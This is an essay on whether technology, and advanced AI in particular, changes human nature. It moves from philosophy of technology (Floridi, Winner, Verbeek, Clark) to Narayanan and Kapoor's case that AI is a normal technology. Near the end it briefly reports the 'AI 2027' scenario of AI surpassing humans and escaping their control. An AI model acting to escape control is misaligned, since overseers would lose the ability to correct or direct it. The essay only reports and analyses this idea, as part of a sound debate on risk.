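# Does technology change what humans are? Advanced AI and the historical record of technological change

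## What it would mean for a technology to change what humans are

People have long argued over whether tools change only what their users can do or also what their users are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, the subject took shape over roughly the last century and a half, and its philosophers have mostly written about what machines do to society and culture. The argument has recently revived around artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to build machines that do work that otherwise requires human thought.

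In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They class AI with electricity and the internet, as a very consequential technology whose effects will take decades and which people can keep under control. A year later the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treated "is AI normal?" as the field's fundamental question. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from the same year, grants Narayanan and Kapoor much of their case on speed. Its author thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but would rather ask whether AI might do more than any earlier technology to transform what it means to be human, and answers yes.

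It is hard to know what evidence would settle that, because "what it means to be human" covers at least five different things.

### Five senses of the phrase

A technology can change human bodies and genes. Dairying is the standard example. Where people kept herds for milk, adults who could digest lactose apparently left more descendants, and the gene variants responsible became common over thousands of years. Biologists call this two-way influence between human practices and genes gene-culture coevolution.

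A technology can also change individual minds without changing genes. Someone who stores every phone number in a phone soon remembers very few of them. Handing a mental task to a tool in this way is usually called cognitive offloading. In his 2007 lecture *The Future Development of the Information Society*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi expected people to hand over memories, routine tasks and decisions to artificial agents. Only experiments can show whether an ability decays or stays intact but unused when a tool takes over its work.

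Farming changed social organisation, as people who had lived by hunting and gathering came to live in large, settled civilisations. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) counts this transition among the most extreme in human history. A child carried at birth from a foraging band to an early city would presumably have grown up like any other city-dweller, because the difference lay in the surrounding society.

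A technology can also change self-understanding, the picture people have of themselves, without changing their genes, memory or form of government. In 1959 the American satellite Explorer VI sent back the first photograph of the Earth from orbit. Floridi (2014) argues in *The Fourth Revolution* that space exploration of this kind let people see their planet from outside, as something small and fragile.

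In the remaining sense, a technology would change what humans are if it took their place as the most capable decision-makers. This has already happened in the small domain of chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. The worry is that the same might become true of investment, medicine, war and government. A similar worry appears in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel influenced by the Industrial Revolution and Darwin, in which the citizens of an imaginary country have outlawed machines for fear that they would steadily improve and replace humankind.

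Whether losing a place changes what humans are depends on whether one takes humans to be a certain kind of organism or a certain kind of actor in the world, and no experiment will decide that. Losing a place does not in itself alter a person. The tallest man in a village stays the same height when a taller one moves in. Philosophers call this a "mere Cambridge change", meaning that something different is now true of a person who has not changed. Such a change can still be important, as it is when a king is deposed, even though he is physically the same.

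A technology can do any one of these things without the others. Nuclear weapons, for example, transformed war and diplomacy but did not change human memory. Narayanan and Kapoor write that there are few biological differences between ancestral and modern humans, but that modern humans, who can alter the planet's climate, are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors. Whether technology has changed what humans are therefore depends on what the phrase means, since technology has barely changed human bodies but has almost entirely remade human powers and societies.

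Much of the disagreement over AI comes from confusing these senses. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about speed concerns social organisation, especially the economy. The 2026 reply rests on the claim that AI, unlike earlier tools, can substitute for human thinking, which bears on humans' role as decision-makers and perhaps on how they see themselves. The decades that factories took to reorganise around electric motors are therefore strong evidence about the economy but weak evidence about who will eventually make the decisions. On decision-making, at least, the two sides do disagree, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay primarily with people and organisations, and the reply doubts that it will.

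### Copernicus, Darwin, Freud and Turing

We can easily mistake a change in our self-understanding for a change in what we are. Floridi has done the most to describe how technology changes self-understanding.

Floridi (2009), in *The Information Society and Its Philosophy*, starts from the idea that science can change how people see the world and themselves, and lists three times it did both. Copernicus removed the Earth, and humanity with it, from the centre of the universe. Darwin showed that all species descend from common ancestors through natural selection, which ended the belief that humans are separate from other animals. Freud argued that much of the mind is unconscious, so people could no longer be sure they knew their own thoughts. Freud was the first to group the three, in 1917, with his own work as the latest. Floridi (2014), in *Rebooting Philosophy*, calls this perspective "blatantly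 self-serving" and suggests that readers who distrust psychoanalysis replace it with cognitive science or neuroscience.

After these three, humans might be peripheral, animal and opaque to themselves, but they could still out-think everything else on Earth. In *The Fourth Revolution*, Floridi traces how they lost this position, beginning well before electronics. Blaise Pascal, who wrote that all human dignity consists in thought, built a calculating machine for his father, a supervisor of taxes at Rouen, and advertised it in 1645 as a relief from work that tires the mind. Six years later, Thomas Hobbes declared in *Leviathan* that reason is nothing but "reckoning", the adding and subtracting of names. If thinking is reckoning, as Hobbes held, and a machine like Pascal's can reckon, then thinking does not belong to humans alone.

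Pascal did not see this difficulty. The consequence became clear only with Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work founded computer science, so Floridi treats him as the leading figure in a fourth revolution. Floridi's neatest evidence is the change in what "computer" means. From the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, the word meant a person who performs calculations, and the US Civil Service once held a competitive exam for the job, with sections on penmanship, algebra and logarithms. By 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing had to write "human computer" when he meant a person.

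Floridi concludes that people are coming to see themselves as "inforgs", informational organisms that share an environment of information with other agents, some of them artificial. He does not think the artificial agents are intelligent in the way that people are, but they can outsmart people in a growing number of tasks. He claims a change in "our conception of what it means to be human". He sets aside changes to bodies and minds, including implants and cyborgs, genetic modification, and even the everyday outsourcing of memory to devices.

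People can change their view of what humans are without humans themselves changing. The Earth was already going round the Sun before Copernicus published, and humans had animal ancestors before anyone knew it. Some of what Floridi says about inforgs fits this pattern. In the 2007 lecture, he writes that digital technologies have brought to light the "intrinsically informational nature" of human agents. If that nature is intrinsic, humans already had it before computers revealed it.

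One complication is that Floridi's own wording varies. In 2007 he held that "we are all becoming" informational organisms, or inforgs, through the "re-ontologization" of our environment and of ourselves, by which he means a re-engineering that transforms a thing's intrinsic nature. That is a claim about what people are. In the corresponding sentence of the 2014 book, he makes the milder claim that people are beginning to *understand* themselves as inforgs because their surroundings, and the agents at work in them, have been transformed. Some readers have taken the stronger version seriously. Byron (2010), for example, in *Floridi's fourth revolution and the demise of ethics*, understands the revolution as opening the door to engineering human nature and ending traditional ethical theory. The milder reading is safer, because the 2014 book treats such engineering as a futuristic prospect and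 bases no argument on it.

The other, deeper complication is that Turing's case differs from the Copernican one. People in 1600 correctly believed that nothing else on Earth could do arithmetic, and engineers later made that belief false. So in the fourth revolution, unlike its predecessors, humans' self-image changed in response to a real change in their standing relative to something else, though that change took place outside human nature. This revolution also links self-understanding to the question of who decides best, which may be why writers on AI so often treat the two as one.

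### Machine learning and general-purpose technologies

Most current AI relies on machine learning. In ordinary programming, somebody writes the rules that a computer follows. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples and a model, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure runs the model on the examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can state it. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, this makes machine learning more general, since programmers no longer have to devise new logic for each new task. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes learning systems as able to adapt their behaviour beyond their original programming, in ways that hinder prediction and control.

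When Narayanan and Kapoor group AI with electricity, they are using a category from economics, the general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced it in 1995 with three criteria. The technology must be pervasive, meaning that a large part of the economy uses it. It must have the potential for continuing technical improvement. It must also prompt further invention in the industries that adopt it, which in turn makes improving the technology more valuable. They called this third criterion "innovational complementarities". The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives much the same criteria. Its historical examples include the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering alongside steam engines, electricity and semiconductors, so the category covers ways of organising work as well as devices. All three criteria concern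 production, and a technology could meet them all without changing people in any of the other senses.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted a scale that reaches further, because writers were calling AI "transformative" while meaning very different amounts of change. They start from what they call practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. An attempt to remove electricity today, for instance, would very likely cost a catastrophic number of lives. They then ask how broad a change is, across the different parts of life, and how extreme. This yields three levels:

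| Level | What changes | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education, irreversibly | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The same, and so extremely that measures of human progress and well-being shift radically | The farming and industrial revolutions |

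The label "transformative AI" can mislead because writers use it for different degrees of change. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition, which many writers still follow, reserves the unqualified term for effects comparable to those of the farming or industrial revolution, which is the top level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale. Someone who calls AI the next electricity is placing it one level lower on that scale.

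The evidence for the top level is thin. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world economic output and war-making capacity from 2000 BCE onwards, and both curves bend sharply only at the industrial revolution. Farming began thousands of years before the chart starts, so ranking it alongside industry depends on a historical judgement about how people lived. It is also not clear that either revolution came from a single invention. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think clusters of technologies brought them about, perhaps together with other social factors. They suggest that AI might amount to a cluster by itself, since one underlying method yields language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. They leave open whether a technology must pass through the lower levels before it reaches the highest. This matters because, if it must, the lower levels would serve as a warning.

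### Determinism, diffusion and reference classes

Technological determinism is the claim that technology, rather than human choice or institutions, fixes the course of social change. The French writer Jacques Ellul came close to it when he portrayed engineers as high priests who cherish technology but cannot steer it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject determinism outright. People can also be alarmed by machines without being determinists. Butler's Erewhonians were deeply alarmed by machines and banned them, which makes sense only if a society can refuse a technology.

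Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a society, including the changes in work, organisation and law that its use requires. It follows invention, which produces a new method, and what Narayanan and Kapoor call innovation, which turns that method into products. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the stages with large language models, the machine-learning systems behind chatbots. The models are the invention, and a code editor built on them is an innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals use such an editor to make simple apps. A firm's decision to buy the editor would count as adoption, but the firm may take years to reorganise its work so that it benefits much from the editor.

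A reference class is the set of past cases judged similar enough to a new case to supply a base rate for it, meaning how often or how fast something usually happens. Forecasts about AI depend heavily on which class is chosen. If AI is grouped with electricity, computers and the internet, large effects can be expected to take decades. If it is grouped with the farming and industrial revolutions, there are only two past cases to average over. The class of "technologies that make decisions better than the people who built them, across most of life" has no members yet, so it provides no base rate.

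## The view that no technology is neutral

Many philosophers of technology would say that every tool changes its users. They usually start by attacking the neutrality thesis, the claim that technologies carry no values of their own, so that good and harm come only from their use. Boaz Miller writes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that academic philosophers of technology widely reject the thesis, but that it is still common among the general public and the people who build technology.

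### Pitt's defence of neutrality

Joseph Pitt's *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014) gives the most thorough defence of the opposing view, that technology is neutral. As Miller reconstructs the argument, Pitt takes a value to be a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act. He then asks opponents to point to the value in the object. A blueprint of a road bridge gives numbers for the clearance and the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one number a human value and the other a mere measurement. He finds no value in the finished bridge either, only bricks, stones and pavement.

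Pitt also asks whose values an object would contain. The president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a source of prestige, a player may see it as a step towards a professional career, and a student may see it as representing everything good about the university. Pitt accepts that engineers weigh cost against safety when they choose how to cast a concrete ceiling, and that the ceiling reflects their choice. But he thinks this makes technology value-laden only in a trivial sense, because all human decisions reflect what people care about. He suspects that people who blame machines are trying to escape blame themselves.

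Miller replies that Pitt's definition settles the question in advance, because steel cannot endorse anything. He instead defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. An artefact then embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. His example is the city bench with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. But applying the test takes some investigation, because a city might answer that the bars help elderly people stand up, and someone would then have to check whether they do.

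Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that objects outlast the opinions of the people who made them. The builders of the New York subway could have planned for passengers with disabilities. To accommodate them now, the city would have to dig up much of the system and move the water, power and communications lines around it. Software also lasts. In 2016, the computers controlling the US nuclear arsenal were still 1970s machines that used eight-inch floppy disks.

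This dispute is partly about words. Pitt can agree that the subway will keep wheelchair users out for another century and still deny that it contains a value. More importantly, his thesis is about values and doesn't rule out any effects. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* gives the usual reply to the gun lobby, that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly. Pitt could accept that too, and could even believe that smartphones have damaged people's memory, since a thing can change people without containing any values.

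The historian Melvin Kranzberg presented his first law to the Society for the History of Technology in 1985: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant that technical developments often have social, human and environmental consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have quite different results in different settings. His example was the insecticide DDT. Western countries banned it because it harmed wildlife, while India kept using it because it saved so many people from malaria.

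### Winner's two claims

The political theorist Langdon Winner wanted to show that technology does more than cause side effects. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and he makes two separate claims about technology's role in them.

One is that the design of a device can settle a question that a community might otherwise have argued over. His best example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut the plants, shook off the fruit and saved about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000, which made sense only for very large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, though the harvest grew. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated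 an estimated 32,000 jobs. Breeders also produced a harder, less tasty tomato that could survive the machine. Nobody had plotted any of this, and two researchers who studied the controversy explicitly said the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry.

The other claim is that some technologies need a particular social order, or at least fit one much better than another. Winner takes the strict version from Friedrich Engels, who argued in 1872 that cotton mill workers would still be subject to discipline after a socialist revolution, because they would all have to keep time with the steam engine. Many supporters of solar power hold the looser version. They think the technology suits a decentralised democracy, but not that it requires one. Winner also distinguishes the order inside a technical system from the order of the society around it. He writes that an atom bomb must have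 a rigid chain of command, whatever kind of state owns it.

The evidence is much better for the looser version. Winner cites the business historian Alfred Chandler, who found that American railways could not run safely without a large hierarchy of managers and that small family firms mostly could not cope. But he also mentions car-assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia, and he leaves open whether hierarchy is necessary or just habitual. The bomb is his clearest case of a technology that requires hierarchy, but it requires only a chain of command, since both democracies and dictatorships have owned bombs. He does worry that the need for control might spread further. If reactors ran on plutonium, which thieves could turn into weapons, governments might feel obliged to watch both nuclear workers and ordinary citizens.

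Winner thinks that societies choose their technologies, so he is not a technological determinist. He thinks they have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before investment, equipment and habit make the choice hard to undo.

### Robert Moses's bridges

Winner's most famous example is a set of about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public construction from the 1920s to the 1970s, built them. Winner, following Robert Caro's 1974 biography, says Moses made them low to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. Poor and black New Yorkers mostly used public transport, so the bridges would have helped keep them away from Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

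The German sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story of the bridges to two interviews in Caro's book. In one, the engineer Sidney Shapiro recalled that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. In the other, the regional planner Lee Koppelman described measuring a bridge with a yardstick, getting eleven feet, and realising what Moses had done. Koppelman inferred the motive from the height, so Shapiro's memory is the only direct testimony.

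The low bridges also have a more ordinary explanation. American parkways generally barred buses, lorries and other commercial vehicles, and Joerges knows of only one exception from the period, near Washington. Taller bridges would have cost much more, and the rules already kept out the vehicles that needed the extra height. Long Island also had ordinary roads and, since 1877, a railway, so black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by other routes. Joerges calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and a structural racist, like nearly everyone in the East Coast establishment of his day, but he doubts that the bridges are evidence of his racism.

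In *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, a reply to critics published the same year, Joerges said he had not set out to disprove Winner's account. That seems somewhat inconsistent with the first article, whose abstract calls the story "counterfactual". Both the motive and the effect of the bridges are now too doubtful to support much of an argument.

One part of the argument does not depend on Moses's motives. A legislature can quickly repeal a ban on buses, but the bridges would still be there. Miller accepts the Moses story for the sake of argument and uses it to show how values can outlast the people who held them. His subway example makes the same point without assuming that anyone had bad motives.

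Joerges also says that the bridges are Winner's only immediately plausible example of a person building a social aim into a thing. Winner also describes a factory owner with a documented motive. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago reaper works to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the organisers of the moulders' union. The machines made worse castings at higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, when the union was already broken. But nobody had designed the machines to break unions. McCormick bought them for that purpose, so Pitt could call this a bad use of a neutral tool. Pitt would find the tomato harvester harder to explain that way, because its size and price shifted power towards the largest growers when they used it as its designers intended.

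### How tools change what people see and choose

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger was less interested in who gains power than in how the world looks to people who live with modern machinery. He did not deny that technologies are instruments but, according to a Northern Public Radio commentary on guns (2022), thought that description was incomplete.

Heidegger's essay "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954) argues that the view of technology as a neutral tool leaves out how modern technology makes everything appear as a stock of resources for people to order up and use. He compares an old wooden bridge over the Rhine with a hydroelectric plant. The bridge joins the banks and leaves the river as it was, while the plant makes the river a supply of water pressure. He thinks that even someone who visits the Rhine for its beauty now encounters it as something the holiday industry offers.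 He adds that people come to count as stock too, and mentions the phrase "human resources".

Anyone who has worked in a large company will probably recognise some of this. His historical claim is very hard to test, because Heidegger gives no way to measure how things appeared to a Roman mine owner or a medieval miller. His account also fits poorly with the belief that tools remake their users, because in it the change in people came before modern technology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards technology's grip on society as a symptom of a mistaken attitude to Being that has been growing for almost 25 centuries.

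The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek studies particular devices. He builds on the American philosopher Don Ihde, who held that technologies mediate between people and the world. Verbeek adds that they also mediate moral choices, and his main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy.

An ultrasound scan changes both how parents see the fetus and what choices they face. It shows the fetus much enlarged on a screen, apart from the mother's body, so parents see it as a separate individual, almost as a baby. It also measures the fetus, including the fold at the back of the neck, whose thickness helps doctors estimate the chance of Down's syndrome. This makes the fetus a possible patient, and its parents, who would once have waited to see what sort of child they had, may now have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. The scan can influence that decision either way, because a bad measurement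 is a reason to end the pregnancy and the picture on the screen makes it harder to do so. Parents who refuse the scan are also making a choice that nobody faced before scans existed.

Miller is sympathetic to this approach but sees a weakness in Verbeek's reliance on descriptions of experience, because experiences differ. Verbeek writes that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman, but to Miller, who carried an M-16 for about three years of military service, the rifle felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager made him feel like a superhero, and that he knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept it. The ultrasound example is less open to this objection, because parents face the new decision however the picture makes them feel. Miller gives a similar example from athletics. Judges once decided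 sprints by eye, but when photo-finish cameras became available, a responsible judge had to use one.

### Humans who were never without tools

Verbeek's examples start with a person and add a device that changes what the person sees and does. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler denied that there had ever been a person without a device. His *Technics and Time*, which began to appear in 1994, retells a Greek myth in which Epimetheus gives fur, claws and speed to the animals and forgets to keep anything for humans, so his brother Prometheus has to steal fire and craft for them. Stiegler concludes that humans never had a complete nature to which tools were later added. He draws on the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan's view that toolmaking and the human body developed together. Stiegler also thinks that tools hold memories, since a stone axe preserves something of how its maker worked and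 so passes on to children a past they never lived through.

The British philosopher Andy Clark reaches a similar view by thinking about minds. He calls humans "natural-born cyborgs" because they rely on instruments, media and notations more than any other creature does. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells his best-known argument, which he made with David Chalmers in 1998. In it, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has dementia and writes everything he learns in a notebook, hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it should count as part of his mind.

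They generalise this as the parity principle, which *Extended active inference* quotes from their article. Under this principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that everyone would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head.

Other philosophers accept that people rely heavily on their surroundings but deny that notebooks are parts of minds, a position that *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls embedded cognition. The difference could matter in court, where stealing Otto's notebook might count as damaging his mind rather than just taking his property. But it is unclear whether any observation could decide between the two positions, and according to *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion*, Clark admits that the extended mind thesis may be impossible to prove empirically. The argument about AI requires only the premise both camps share,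 that human thinking has depended on outside things for as long as anyone can trace it.

### Two conclusions from one premise

A reader of Clark could easily conclude that AI is the latest step in a very old process. If tools have shaped every human mind, then nobody can object to AI on the ground that it will spoil a mind untouched by them. Worrying about chatbots would be like worrying about writing, as some people once did.

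But Clark qualifies this view. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes him as saying that the human organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" of extended thinking, where "currently" implies that this could change. His description is plainly true of Otto, whose notebook contains only what he wrote and does nothing until he opens it. It is less obviously true of someone who asks a chatbot for an essay and receives paragraphs that no person composed.

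Philosophers in this tradition have started to adjust their concepts to fit the newest technology. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the word "midtended" for work that a person and a generative system produce together. They place it between creation that a person steers from within and extended processes such as relying on a notebook. White, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, consider homes and classrooms full of devices that nobody consults but that learn about people in the background. They still apply the idea of the extended mind, but find that its classical conditions, such as the user's trust in the tool, fit these places poorly.

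Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, of the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, start from the same premise but are alarmed by AI. In an essay for The Conversation, they write that people and technology have always evolved together. Writing and print ended old traditions of oral storytelling, and satellite navigation has weakened drivers' sense of direction. They argue that AI threatens choice and chance, which matter more.

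Their argument about choice comes from Aristotle, who held that people acquire practical judgement by exercising it. Managers used to decide whom to hire, which loans to approve and where to send the police. If algorithms make these decisions, the managers get no practice and may never learn to judge well. This prediction is reasonable and testable by experiment, but it is not obviously special to AI, because a bank clerk who had to follow a printed rulebook also got little practice.

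On chance, they argue that recommendation systems offer people more of what they already liked, while prediction makes everyday life ever less surprising. They fear that people will become "less and less like us", and they wonder whether states will go on protecting the rights of predictable creatures. This confuses being predicted with becoming predictable. A woman whose husband can always guess her order in a restaurant is not changed by his guessing, and she has not lost any rights. She would change only if he kept handing her the same page of the menu until she forgot the rest. Recommendation systems might do something like that, but the essay gives no measurements showing that they do.

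By July 2023, after chatbots arrived, Eisikovits (2023) had added student essays to the list, because teachers use them to teach critical thinking. He expects humanity to survive these losses, but in an impoverished form. Andreescu (2025), in *Existence hacked*, goes further and holds that algorithms, which now act as partners, mentors and authority figures, reach into the core of what it means to be human.

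All of these writers need a premise beyond the one they share with Clark. Drivers lost some of their sense of direction, but hardly anyone concluded that they were less human. To argue that losing judgement would be worse, these writers must hold that judgement is more central to being human than navigation is. That may well be right, but it comes from a theory of human nature such as Aristotle's, not from the history of technology.

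### Whether the premise singles out AI

If every technology changes people, then forks do too, so the claim cannot be used to show how AI differs from a fork. It does rule out dismissing worries about AI on the grounds that AI is just a tool, since tools have changed people before. It also rules out arguing that AI must be exceptional merely because it changes people.

A recent political objection faces the same difficulty. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk given on 23 November, Audrey Watters (2026) attacks the word "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's title. She points out that the two called much of AI "snake oil" in a 2024 book, and asks whether AI has since begun to work as advertised or people have become used to the false claims. She believes the latter but offers little argument for it. She grants that they chose "normal" to resist predictions of doom, and that she may be reading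 them ungenerously. Her main complaint is that the word makes technology seem to follow a fixed path called progress, when particular people with money and power choose its direction.

She draws her historical support from David Noble's *Forces of Production*, a study of automation in post-war American industry. Noble argued that engineers align themselves with owners and government agencies because they could not otherwise practise their profession. His research, which Winner had also used, compared two ways of automating machine tools. Both used similar electronic and mechanical parts, but Noble found that the choice between them had serious consequences for the balance of power between managers and workers.

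Watters partly misreads Narayanan and Kapoor. She takes "normal" to mean mundane, but they apply the word even to electricity, and they are not determinists. She is right that calling a technology normal leaves out who chose its design and who gains from it. But Noble was writing about machine tools, which are a very normal technology, so Watters's complaint gives no reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

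A useful test would have to give different answers for different tools, and Clark's remark about the most active element comes closest to one. For any task, one can ask whether the person or the tool does most of the thinking. The person does most of it when using a notebook, while a pocket calculator does most of it only for arithmetic and a chess program only for chess. AI would differ from earlier tools if it did most of the thinking in most of what people do, including the decisions they now regard as their own.

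## The view that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do more and more of the work, but not to take over most human thinking. They expect people to specify what they want done and check the results. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to make three claims. As a description, it means that current AI is a tool. As a prediction, it means that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future and that its largest effects will take decades. As a prescription, it means that people should treat AI as a tool and keep control of it, which they think requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

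In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction, because they think human choices could still lead to radically different futures. They present the prediction as their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. The prescription makes the prediction harder to test. If a bank let an AI system run its lending unchecked, a critic could call this evidence against the prediction, while Narayanan and Kapoor could say the bank had ignored their advice.

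### From invention to diffusion

The prediction rests on a causal chain in which people invent a method, develop products from it, and adopt those products, whose use then spreads across society. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that something limits the speed of each step.

Invention is the quickest stage, but researchers tend to herd around popular ideas, which slows it. For decades most of them neglected neural networks, the method behind today's AI. Now a single design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas catch on less easily in fields that publish more papers. Computing costs also slow invention. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because everything after invention would still take time.

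Turning a method into a useful product often requires practice in the real world. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. Better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions, which supplies better data for the next version. This process took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could expand each round only slightly beyond the last. Many trades also depend on unwritten knowledge, so AI developers may have to repeat the process in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

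Reliability is a further obstacle. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considers an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) with an accuracy of 70 per cent. If it succeeds every time on the same 70 tasks out of 100, a firm can give it those 70. If it fails unpredictably on any task, it is nearly useless for automation. His team found that standard agent tests did not distinguish the two cases. The team also measured models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen dramatically but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

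Adoption depends on habits, because even when a company offers a new product to hundreds of millions of people in a day, they still have to learn where it helps and where it goes wrong. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people no longer have to wait for the hardware. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet often waited years for computers to become affordable, and in the meantime they practised at work or at a friend's house. Now everyone gets each new AI capability at once and has to keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion slightly faster but made it feel dramatically faster.

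AI spreads most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Even where safety is not the obstacle, organisations have to change how they work, as factories did for electric motors. Some fail to do so for a very long time, and air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of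 the twentieth century.

This account is convincing for hospitals, but less so for new firms. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan in 2026, agreed that existing companies are hard to reform, but suggested that founders might structure new ones so that AI can replace more of the human judgement. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with critics who accept his timescale but expect a larger transformation.

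### Power rather than intelligence

Slow change could still end with machines in charge, so Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument about who will hold power. They reject the popular picture that ranks species on a line by intelligence and puts future AI far beyond humans. They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone place them on a single line. More importantly, they think the thing to measure is power, the ability to modify one's environment, because AI's effects depend on it rather than on intelligence.

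Human power has grown enormously while human biology has barely changed, so the growth must have come from knowledge and tools. That is why "AI as Normal Technology" calls modern humans "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors. In his keynote, Narayanan imagines a traveller from the ancient past to whom people today seem superintelligent, although they have only had more schooling and better equipment.

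If AI is one more tool, any improvement in AI also makes the people who use it more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that an AI system should be compared with a person using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the system alone would be more intelligent. For this reason, they call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They accept that biology limits human speed, which is why computers win at chess. But they think that few real tasks need superhuman speed, and that where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in overall control. In many other areas, including forecasting and persuasion, they expect trained people to do about as well as anything could.

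On this view, technology has always changed what humans can do while leaving human biology much the same, and AI would continue the pattern. It could change people's abilities and societies as deeply as electricity did, but people would still make the important decisions.

Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans and escapes their control within a few years. He objected that evolution on the African savanna never rewarded accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think human brains have reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they never supposed early humans could predict an election. In their view, people forecast better with better polls, training and software, some of which AI may supply.

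This answers Alexander's point about evolution, but not a similar objection. Tools have made people powerful because people had to operate them, as someone has to throw a spear. A chess program gains almost nothing from a human partner, and we cannot conclude from history that people will stay powerful if most tools become like chess programs. The argument also compares humans only with other humans. Large differences between brains evidently do matter, since a chimpanzee could not run a power station however many tools it had.

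By July 2026, Narayanan was describing a race between people who use AI and AI systems that act alone. He thinks people can make sure they win. This position is more cautious than calling superintelligence incoherent, because it allows that people could lose.

### What follows for risk

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power also determines their approach to safety. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable system will acquire power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

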